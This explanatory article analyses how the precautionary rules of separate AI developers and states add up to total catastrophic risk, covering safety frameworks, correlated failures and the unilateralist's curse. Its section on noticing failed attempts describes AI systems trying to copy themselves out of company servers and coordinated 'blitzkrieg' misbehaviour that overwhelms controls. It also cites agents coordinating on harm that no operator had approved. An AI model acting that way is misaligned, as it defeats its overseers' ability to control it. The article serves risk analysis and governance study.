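# Aggregate risk when AI developers and states each apply their own precautionary rules

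## What counts as a precautionary rule, and what is aggregate risk?

In the governance of advanced AI, aggregate risk is the probability or expected amount of catastrophic harm from all developers and states together over a stated period. Nobody decides on that quantity directly. A handful of companies build the most capable models, a few governments restrict or buy them, and each uses its own rule to decide when a danger is serious enough to add safeguards, delay or stop. Such a rule is precautionary if it calls for action when serious harm is plausible but not yet proven. The question is whether decisions that each follow such a rule correctly can add up to a total risk that none of the actors would have accepted.

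### The actors

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable general AI models of its time. The group is small. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades developers' safety practices twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek in China, and Mistral in France. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also train large models and have published safety policies.

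States act mainly as hosts to AI companies, and can regulate the companies on their territory or intervene in a single release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its public release, citing national security. A state could also run its own AI project, which would make it both developer and regulator. No international authority sets a limit for all states.

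### Precaution in law

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). States are to apply a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities", and where a threat is serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off cost-effective protection. This is a fairly weak rule, because it removes an excuse for waiting without specifying what a state must do. The duty also falls on each state separately, in proportion to its means, so two neighbours can both comply while taking very different measures. Principle 14 says states should cooperate to keep severely harmful activities from moving to other countries, which suggests the delegates at Rio recognised that strict rules in one state can push such activities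 into another.

A stronger version came out of the 1998 Wingspread conference, a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists. They called for precautionary measures when an activity threatens harm, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most versions share three elements: a possible harm, uncertainty about it, and an action in response. They differ on how serious the harm must be and how strong the evidence.

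Two careful actors with the same evidence can also do opposite things, each correctly following its own precautionary rule. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake that iron acetate might save, though the lake might also recover without treatment or die despite it. The chemical does some harm to animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake is scored at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5, the worst case is −12 for doing nothing and −17 for treating the lake. Maximin, one candidate for a precautionary rule, picks the option with the least bad worst case, so it favours doing nothing. Minimax regret, another candidate, picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. It favours treatment, which has a largest regret of 5, against 7 for doing nothing when treatment would have saved the lake. Both rules have serious defenders as the right reading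 of precaution.

It is unsettled whether the precautionary principle binds states on AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact contours.

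### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Companies have meanwhile written rules for themselves, called safety frameworks. Each is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish one.

Most frameworks are built around if-then rules, which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, describes as two thresholds in sequence. The first is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Once a model crosses it, the developer adds safeguards and then applies the second threshold, which is whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model.

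OpenAI's policy for biology and chemistry, as of late 2025, is an example. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces the clauses in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then holds back deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, and halts further development until it has specified them.

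Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, and advanced autonomous behaviour. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers define their risk tiers differently, test at different intervals, and promise different responses to a bad result, ranging from pausing development to deleting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

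### Numerical limits

Older hazardous industries set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

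Koessler and her co-authors consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds because they refer to harm itself. But they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions, so they advised AI companies to decide mainly by capability and use risk limits to help choose the capability thresholds. The amount of computation used in training is a still cruder trigger, which the EU's AI Act sets at 10²⁵ operations for its stricter duties. Koessler and her co-authors treat it only as a first filter.

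Capability remains the usual proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dangerous ability shows that harm is possible, but that the likelihood of harm also depends on who the attackers are and what else they need. xAI's framework does include numbers, but they measure the model's behaviour rather than the likelihood of harm. One condition for release in late 2025 was that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in a biology and chemistry test.

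Even a true risk limit applies only per flight-hour or per plant. The total harm a country should expect also depends on how many aircraft fly and how many plants run, which a per-unit limit does not control. In aviation, at least, a regulator with authority over the whole industry sets the limit, whereas frontier AI developers mostly set their own.

### Three developers, three kinds of risk

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each accept at most a 1% chance per year that their systems cause a catastrophe, and each is exactly at that limit. That 1% is each developer's absolute risk, the total risk its systems pose with safeguards in place. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds compared with a stated baseline. Aggregate risk is the risk from all three developers together, and it depends on how their individual risks are related.

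| | Separate accidents, each independent of the others | One attacker who could use any of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk of each developer | 1% | 1% |
| Marginal risk of C, against a world with no AI | 1 point | 1 point |
| Marginal risk of C, against a world with A and B | 0.98 points | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | 2.97% | 1% |

In the first case, the total risk is nearly three times what any one developer accepted. In the second, the attacker needs only one model, so the world is no safer if just one of A, B and C withdraws. Each can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the world faces a 1% annual chance of catastrophe that would vanish if none of them released anything.

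How much risk a model appears to add depends largely on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists several baselines in use or under discussion: human performance on a task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. If C's previous model carried a risk of 0.9%, C could accurately describe its new one as adding a tenth of a percentage point.

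Some critics would drop the concept of marginal risk. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be just three to ten times lower than the total, which is little comfort. A reply disputes the arithmetic with an example of three developers who have independent risks of 80% each. The total is then 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%, a difference of about a thirtieth. The post's rule of thumb works when the risks are small and separate, but fails when they are large or when they overlap as in the right-hand column. In those cases a small marginal figure is correct, but readers can infer almost nothing about the total from it.

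### What "locally correct" means

A decision is locally correct if the actor properly applies its own rule to its own evidence, taking other actors' conduct as given. A developer that skips a test, hides a bad result or moves a threshold to suit a launch date fails this standard. If disaster follows, carelessness or bad faith explains it, and the remedy is enforcement. The harder question is whether aggregate risk can still be too high when every developer tests competently, reports honestly and goes ahead only after finding itself within its limit.

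The definition requires the developer to reach its estimate honestly and with due care, but the estimate need not be true, since a sound test can still mislead. The definition also doesn't require the developer to ask what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. C decides what to do in a world that already contains A and B. A truly cautious actor might consider the total risk as well, but its rule would then have to include a view of what the others will do and what its own share should be, and current frameworks rarely contain either.

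Real decisions are hard to judge by this standard because the rules are loose. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and phrases such as "as appropriate" qualify the promises to pause. Almost any decision can be correct under such rules. A more revealing test is therefore to imagine developers who apply clear rules in good faith, and to see whether the total risk is still too high.

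The gap exists even within a single company. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks mostly set criteria for one kind of risk at a time, and that criteria for the combined risk are often absent or implicit. A developer with no method for combining its own biological and cyber risks is poorly equipped to include risks from other actors.

### How common the rules are

METR compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine use capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have both kinds of halting condition, and Cohere has neither. The count is generous, because it includes Nvidia's framework for a reference to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes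 the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled within the year. But METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed no framework for six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

Governments have begun to turn frameworks into duties. California's law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI undertake to proceed with a model only if the "systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable. Under that wording, the test applies to one developer's model at a time.

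In the most recent count, from July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that five of the nine companies it assessed had published and updated frameworks. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had none, and the institute urged Mistral to publish a full one. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing what competitors do. METR's figures therefore describe only late 2025. For Anthropic, they are based on version 2.2 of its policy, but METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, up to 3.4.

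### Five ways the total can go wrong

Even if each decision is correct on its own, the total risk can become too high in at least five ways. First, risks accumulate when many developers each stay within a modest limit but together exceed any limit they would have chosen. Second, the most optimistic judgment prevails, because a dangerous system is released as soon as one developer thinks it safe, however many others hold back. Third, baselines can drift, so that each new model adds little to the risk already present while the overall level climbs. Fourth, restraint can displace activity, as customers, researchers or computing power move from the developer or country that stops to one that does not. Fifth, a developer or state that fears a less careful rival may try to pre-empt it by acting first, which gives the rival the same reason to hurry.

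## How do individually acceptable risks add up?

Suppose N developers each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe over the same period, and what happens at one has no bearing on the others. Each developer avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one catastrophe is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^N

For small values of p, the result is slightly less than N times p. Ten developers at 1% each give a total of 9.6%.

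N can also stand for releases, or anything else that carries a separate risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe for one deployment window, the period that an approval covers. Sixty releases at 0.1% each carry a total risk of 5.8%, whether they come from sixty companies or from six companies with ten releases each.

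To keep the total risk at T, each of N developers may take a risk of 1 − (1 − T)^(1/N). If ten developers share a total of 1%, each may take only about 0.1%, a tenth of what it could take alone.

Whether 9.6% is too much depends partly on the benefits. Countries tolerate more aviation deaths in total when more people fly, because more people also benefit from flying. This argument is weaker for ten AI developers that each pose a 1% risk, because ten companies selling similar models do not bring ten times the benefit of one. And unlike a plane crash, which does not stop other planes from flying, a catastrophe that ended civilisation would destroy the benefits of all ten.

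### Months, years and laboratories

Risk under a monthly limit accumulates over time in the same way. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests as an example that each company stay below 1% existential risk per month. Gan (2026) calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a 1% monthly risk from a single company comes to about 11% in a year.

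The group worked backward from a total risk to get its example. It imagined an 18-month period that starts with AI that fully automates coding and ends with AI that beats top human experts at nearly every mental task. It supposed that the chance of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75% at full speed, and that regulation could cut this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies, 40% works out at roughly 1% per company per month. At that limit, three companies would reach a combined risk of 42% over the 18 months, but ten would reach 84%. Keeping the combined risk from ten companies to 40% would require a monthly limit below 0.3% per company.

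The total risk also depends on development taking 18 months. Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which grows with every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger model, which grows with every step. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months. If the three companies took 30 months, a limit of 1% a month would permit a total risk of 60%. Going slowly may still be safer because safety research can reduce the monthly risk, but the limit alone does not guarantee this.

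Biosafety researchers have long added up risks in this way for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* states that the risk from one facility in one year is probably low, but is much higher over many years and facilities. It also reports that, as of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals.

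Estimating p is the hard part. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, reports two very different estimates. The epidemiologists Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of creating a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, which comes to a total of 1.4% to 13% for 14 laboratories over ten years. The virologist Ron Fouchier, allowing for the special precautions in his own bird flu experiments, arrived at one pandemic every 33 billion years. Another researcher, Lynn Klotz, estimated in 2012 perhaps a 50% chance of an escape from a high-containment laboratory within five and a half years, but he now calls that result out of date, according to the magazine Undark. These researchers had decades of recorded accidents to work from, while AI developers have a much shorter record of systems that are soon obsolete.

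### When failures share a cause

The formula holds only if the failures are independent. If every developer's systems share a single fault that causes a catastrophe either at all of them or at none, the total risk is p, regardless of the number of developers. However the failures overlap, the total is always between p and N times p.

In a simple model of the cases in between, part of each developer's 1% risk comes from a fault that all the developers share, and the rest comes from faults specific to that developer.

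| Part of each developer's 1% that comes from a shared fault | Total for three developers | Total for ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Half | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| Nine-tenths | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| All | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Even when nine-tenths of the risk is common to everyone, ten developers together pose nearly twice the risk of one.

Some overlap is likely, since developers use similar methods, similar data and often the same tools. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which takes the insurer's point of view, lists several ways many losses could occur at once. An attacker could poison training data that every developer uses, or find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safeguards) that works on all models. A flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to other software, could expose most agents together. A mistake in a safety standard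 that everyone follows could have the same effect.

Tests of language models confirm that their ordinary mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more correlated errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models and found that pairs that produce text more similarly share more wrong answers, though the association is modest. They conclude that the number of providers is a poor indicator of whether models will fail together.

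*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows that overlap in the errors of nine AI models made it less likely that at least one would be wrong, but far more likely that all of them would be. Kohli gave the models, which came from seven families, 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models were wrong on between 28% and 36% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, at least one model would have been wrong on 97% of the questions, and all nine on practically none. Instead, at least one was wrong on 71%, and all nine on 5%.

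Kohli summarises the overlap by saying that the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With 2.2 as N and an average error rate of 32%, the formula would predict at least one error on 58% of the questions, but the actual figure was 71%. The prediction is too low because 2.2 measures how much reliability a majority vote gains from extra models, and overlap reduces that gain more than it reduces the chance that at least one model fails. These were also errors on a reading test, so they are weak evidence of how often dangerous failures at different developers would coincide.

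Ten developers who each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe can expect 0.1 catastrophes between them, whether or not they share a fault. If their failures are independent, catastrophes will nearly always come one at a time. If all ten share the same fault, there is a 1% chance of ten together. If one catastrophe would kill everyone, the shared fault is clearly better, because the other nine would add no deaths. For smaller disasters it may be worse, because a society that could recover from any one of them might not survive ten at once.

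Overlap matters just as much when adding up different kinds of risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, on the assumption that companies and governments had taken cost-effective precautions. The experts still gave every risk more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and gave five of the risks more than 10%. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 77%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it could be little more than 10%. The true figure is presumably somewhere between, because the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. The study acknowledges that biases may have inflated the experts' estimates, but even if those estimates were several times too high, either total would be alarming.

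### When someone notices a failed attempt

The formula also treats p as fixed, even if people learn something between trials. Clymer and colleagues call it naive partly for this reason. They consider a developer that runs many AI systems, any of which might try to cause a catastrophe, for example by copying itself out of the company's servers. In their simplest version, if the developer catches one trying, it shuts down all its systems until it has a new safety case.

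Say each attempt succeeds with probability s, the developer catches it with probability c, and otherwise it fails without anyone noticing. After an unnoticed failure, the next attempt faces the same odds. A catastrophe then happens only if some attempt succeeds before the developer catches one, and the probability of that is

s / (s + c)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 19% chance of discovery, and discovery ends the attempts, the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most 5%, no matter how many there are. Ignoring discovery would give 63% after a hundred attempts. The risk stays low because discovery is 19 times as likely as success.

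This correction is substantial but limited. Clymer and his co-authors point out that the attempts are not really independent, because a system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the developer's defences. They suggest accounting for this by giving systems some practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed.

The response must also include everyone who faces the same danger. Suppose ten developers each face the 5% risk just described, and each shuts down only its own systems when it catches an attempt. The total risk is then 40%. If all ten shut down their systems as soon as any one of them caught an attempt, the total would be at most 5%. This would require developers to share information, and there has been some progress on that. The AI Futures Project reports that many companies have begun giving METR details relevant to risk, including safety incidents.

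Noticing failures helps only if they come one after another. Clymer and colleagues describe a "blitzkrieg", in which many systems misbehave at once and overwhelm the developer's controls before it can react. Systems that share a fault are the most likely to do this. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. When systems share a fault, the formula is therefore too pessimistic, but the correction for learning is too optimistic.

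### Overdetermined catastrophes

The more likely a catastrophe already is, the less risk one more developer can add. If N independent developers each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the last one adds p(1 − p)^(N−1) to the total. With ten developers at 1%, the tenth adds 0.9 percentage points, almost the full 1 point. In the earlier example of three developers at 80%, the third adds only 3.2 points to the total of 99.2%, because the other two would probably have caused a catastrophe without it.

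Any of the three developers can count itself as the third, so their marginal risks sum to 9.6 points, out of a total of 99.2. The remaining 89.6 points cover the cases in which at least two developers would have caused a catastrophe. No single developer could have prevented the catastrophe in those cases by stopping, so they are not part of any developer's marginal risk. For ten developers at 1%, by contrast, the marginal risks sum to 9.1 points out of 9.6, which leaves out very little of the total.

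Overdetermination was the main objection in the comments on the LessWrong post that rejected marginal risk altogether. The AI researcher David Scott Krueger evidently wrote the post, since it promotes The Real AI, a newsletter linked from his forum profile.

Krueger's post begins with an analogy to a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. Its conduct does not become acceptable because another laboratory is just as careless. The post then says that if a rule lets each company add one percentage point of risk a month, ten companies can add ten points a month, so the permitted rate rises in proportion to the number of companies. This holds at low levels of risk but stops holding as the total rises, because each addition overlaps with more of the risk already there.

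The reply that made this objection used the 80% as the first of two stages. In its scenario, each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and only a 10% chance of having made that AI safe by then. The first to succeed decides the outcome for the whole world. The chance of disaster is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. Most of the danger is already present with one developer. The commenter agreed that the scenario was terrible and that such calculations ignore both the possibility of coordination and the greater chance that someone will defect when there are more parties.

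Krueger accepted the correction and said his rule of thumb was more accurate for smaller risks. The main weakness he had in mind was that the risks are correlated, because the developers all use similar technology. He added that at a risk of 80%, a developer would hardly want to go first, which would turn the problem into a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating as long as the others do too. In a footnote he noted that having more developers might increase competition and risk-taking. If so, p rises with N, and the formula understates the total risk.

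Another commenter objected that people who work at AI companies defend their work because they believe they are improving the odds of a good future, not on the grounds that it adds little risk. Krueger answered that he was criticising the use of marginal risk as an institutional standard, whatever individuals believe.

The objection's arithmetic is correct, but it is a weak defense of the standard. If the three developers at 80% each decide by marginal risk, each finds that withdrawing would lower the total risk by only 3.2 percentage points, and all three may go ahead. If they all withdrew, they would remove the full 99.2 points.

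### Harms that no single model carries

The analysis so far assumes that each catastrophe starts with a particular developer, so that every developer has a p to estimate, but some harms may not work that way. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this process to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

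Her main example is set in 2040. Forged media have made rational public debate almost impossible, insecure household devices give attackers a way into power grids, surveillance has spread through democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. At first, a society might have managed any one of these problems in isolation. But each makes the others worse, so their combined harm is much greater than the sum of the harms each would cause separately.

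A toy example shows how the formula can miss this risk. Suppose a society can absorb eight units of disruption a year, and ten developers each add one. None could cause a collapse alone, so each can honestly report a p of zero, and the formula gives a total of zero. Yet together they add more disruption than the society can absorb. Adding small probabilities more carefully would not help, because the danger depends on the total disruption and how much the society can absorb.

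Kasirzadeh's argument shows that catastrophe could happen this way, but she gives no probability for it and doesn't specify where the critical thresholds are. The process would also be hard to spot. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that the harm can build up through many uses and decisions without any single event that reveals the pattern. For instance, an institution that keeps relying on similar AI recommendations may reinforce the same bias across many cases. Finding it requires studying a long sequence of decisions, which a pre-release test of one model at one moment does not do.

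The definitions in safety frameworks can exclude such harms. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, which defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The word "directly" excludes most accumulative harm. Read literally, the second condition also excludes overdetermined catastrophes, because if any one of three models would have been enough to cause a disaster, removing one would not have prevented it.

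Models that developers have judged safe separately can also do more harm when someone uses them together. Yet most assessments still focus on isolated models, according to Ziosi and colleagues, and methods for testing interacting systems remain underdeveloped. Kasirzadeh suggests building simulators of how models interact, though she warns against relying on them as the only safeguard.

Responsibility can be just as hard to assign during development. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger describe a risk they call uncoordinated development, in which a dangerous system emerges from the work of several teams and no single team is responsible for it. Each team could apply its own capability threshold to its component, correctly find that the component falls below the threshold, and continue.

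### Why a limit per company leaves the total open

Limiting each company's risk does not usefully limit the total risk if the number of companies can grow. At 1% a year each, 69 independent companies would have a 50% chance of causing at least one catastrophe within a year. At the same rate, the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades would have about a 60% chance over ten years.

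The total risk also depends on what each limit applies to. If a limit applies to each release, a company that replaces its model every month is allowed twelve times the annual risk of one that does so once a year. If it applies to each company, two developers that merge lose half their combined allowance, even if they keep running the same systems.

Total risk rises more slowly when developers share the same faults, but it still rises with every new entrant as long as each developer has some risk of its own, however small. Shared learning could cap the total, but only if developers catch failures in time and all of them respond.

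No developer controls how many others there are. Suppose three developers each limit their annual risk to 0.33% to keep the world's total at 1%. If seven more enter and adopt the same limit, the total rises to 3.3%. Returning to 1% with equal shares would require all ten to cut their risk to 0.1%, even though nothing about the original three's systems has changed. Some proposals therefore set a fixed total and divide it among the actors, which requires someone with the authority to reduce every share when a new company enters.

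## Why does the most optimistic actor decide for everyone?

In the calculations so far, each developer knows its own risk. In practice developers have to estimate it, and some estimates will be too low. If any one developer can make a release that affects everyone, other developers' overestimates do not offset these errors. A harmful release happens as soon as one developer mistakes it for beneficial, and this becomes more likely as the number of developers grows.

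*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. In one of its examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen conclude that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, so the planet cools for all of them. In a real case, a grazier named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits before him. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

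The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Unlike bidders, who want a bargain for themselves, the actors in the unilateralist's curse are all trying to do what is best for everyone.

### The formula

Suppose N actors are each considering the same initiative. Nobody knows its true value to the common good, V*, which may be positive or negative. Each actor's estimate is V* plus a random error, independent of the others' errors. F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. Each actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive.

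If V* is negative, an actor correctly holds back as long as its error is no greater than −V*, which has probability F(−V*). All N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

This is the same formula as the one for accumulating risk, except that each actor contributes a chance of misjudgment instead of a chance of an accident.

In the paper's main case, V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single actor then goes ahead by mistake 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 49.9% with four actors, which the paper rounds to "passing 50%", and 57.8% with five.

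Each of these actors is unbiased, as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it. The average of their five estimates is usually close to the truth. But the highest of the five determines whether the initiative goes ahead, and it is too high by 1.16 on average. Underestimates do much less damage. If V* were +1, all five actors would have to wrongly hold back to prevent the initiative, which has a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

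The chance of a mistake also depends on the size of the harm. With five actors, it rises to 84% if V* is −0.5 and falls to 11% if V* is −2. So if people can judge large harms as accurately as small ones, the curse mostly produces mildly bad initiatives.

### What one actor can do about it

An actor that knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it without talking to anyone. Its choice matters only if all the others have decided against the initiative, because otherwise someone will act anyway. In that case, its own estimate of the initiative's value is probably the highest in the group. It should therefore assume that the others have all decided against the initiative when it judges whether to act. Experienced bidders make a similar correction when they bid less than they think an item is worth.

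Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious such an actor should be. They assume that V* comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that every actor knows this, knows how large the errors tend to be, and follows the same rule. With two actors, each should then go ahead only if its own estimate is above 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1, which reduces the chance of a mistake at V* = −1 from 49.9% to 8.8%. It also means that a good initiative with a value of +1 fails to happen about 6% of the time, instead of almost never.

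The threshold reduces the chance of a mistake much less if only one actor adopts it. If the other three still act on any positive estimate, that chance is 42%. But an actor that shares the group's goal has no reason to deviate. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that when identical actors cannot communicate, no single actor can do better by deviating from the strategy that is best for all of them to share. In an arms race, however, each side may gain by deviating.

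The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people often forget that the curse applies only to naive actors. In its main example, 15 researchers must each decide whether to publish a possibly dangerous paper. Each one's private impression of whether publication would be good is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their impressions, a harmful paper will almost certainly come out. A more thoughtful researcher realises that their choice to publish matters only if the other 14 have stayed silent, presumably because they think publication is a bad idea, and so stays silent too. But if everyone reasons like this, silence is no longer evidence of what anyone thinks, and each researcher should trust their own impression again.

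Researchers can escape this loop by acting at random. Each one who thinks publication would be good publishes with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time, compared with 99% for naive researchers. Individual rationality therefore helps a lot, but much less than talking to each other and taking a majority vote, which would get it wrong less than 2% of the time.

### The principle of conformity

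Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a general remedy. Under this principle, anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough that the group no longer acts too often. They describe three models for achieving this.

In the collective deliberation model, the actors share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. This would be ideal if it always worked, but the actors may not know who the others are, and people who have seen the same evidence often still disagree. They can also disagree about whether to share the evidence at all, for instance when it is a recipe for a weapon.

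Under the meta-rationality model, each actor should adjust its beliefs because others may see things differently. The thresholds above are one version of this approach. A theorem by Robert Aumann implies that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot disagree. Real people rarely start from the same assumptions, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most could do the calculations anyway.

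In the moral deference model, actors keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Even an arbitrary rule would work, such as letting the tallest person decide, because one person is as likely to overestimate an action's value as to underestimate it. More realistic rules are to obey existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they had discussed the dangers together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

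When an initiative has global effects, obeying national law is not enough to avoid the unilateralist's curse. The country with the most favourable view of the initiative is the most likely to allow it, so the same problem arises among states.

A vote also raises the question of who should take part. If only those able to carry out the initiative can vote, the result may lean towards going ahead, because people who thought it a bad idea never acquired the means to do it. This seems a serious problem for AI. A vote among frontier developers would leave out everyone who declined to start an AI company because they considered it too dangerous, as well as the billions of people the outcome would affect.

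### When any one actor can block

The curse also works in reverse when an initiative needs everyone's cooperation. The most pessimistic actor then decides, and good initiatives fail too often. In Norse mythology, for example, the god Baldr could return from the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and he stayed there because one giantess refused. The formula for this case is the same, with the sign of V* reversed.

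The table compares different ways for five actors to decide, using the same errors as before.

| How the five actors decide | Chance that a harmful initiative (V* = −1) happens | Chance that a good initiative (V* = +1) does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can go ahead on a positive estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Any one can go ahead on an estimate above 1 | 10.9% | 3.1% |
| One actor, chosen in advance, decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
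| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| They act on the average of their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Any one can block | 0.01% | 57.8% |

For AI, a single act can be both forms of the curse. If a pause in training works only when every developer joins, a developer that thinks the pause is a mistake can spoil it by continuing to train. Giving every developer a veto over new training would prevent this but would cause the opposite error, as veto rules in treaties can.

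### Releasing and training AI models

The closest match in AI is the release of a model's weights for anyone to download. One release makes the model available everywhere and can't be undone. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, fix safeguards or withdraw the model. If the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades each judged such a release independently, and its true value were −1, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 79%.

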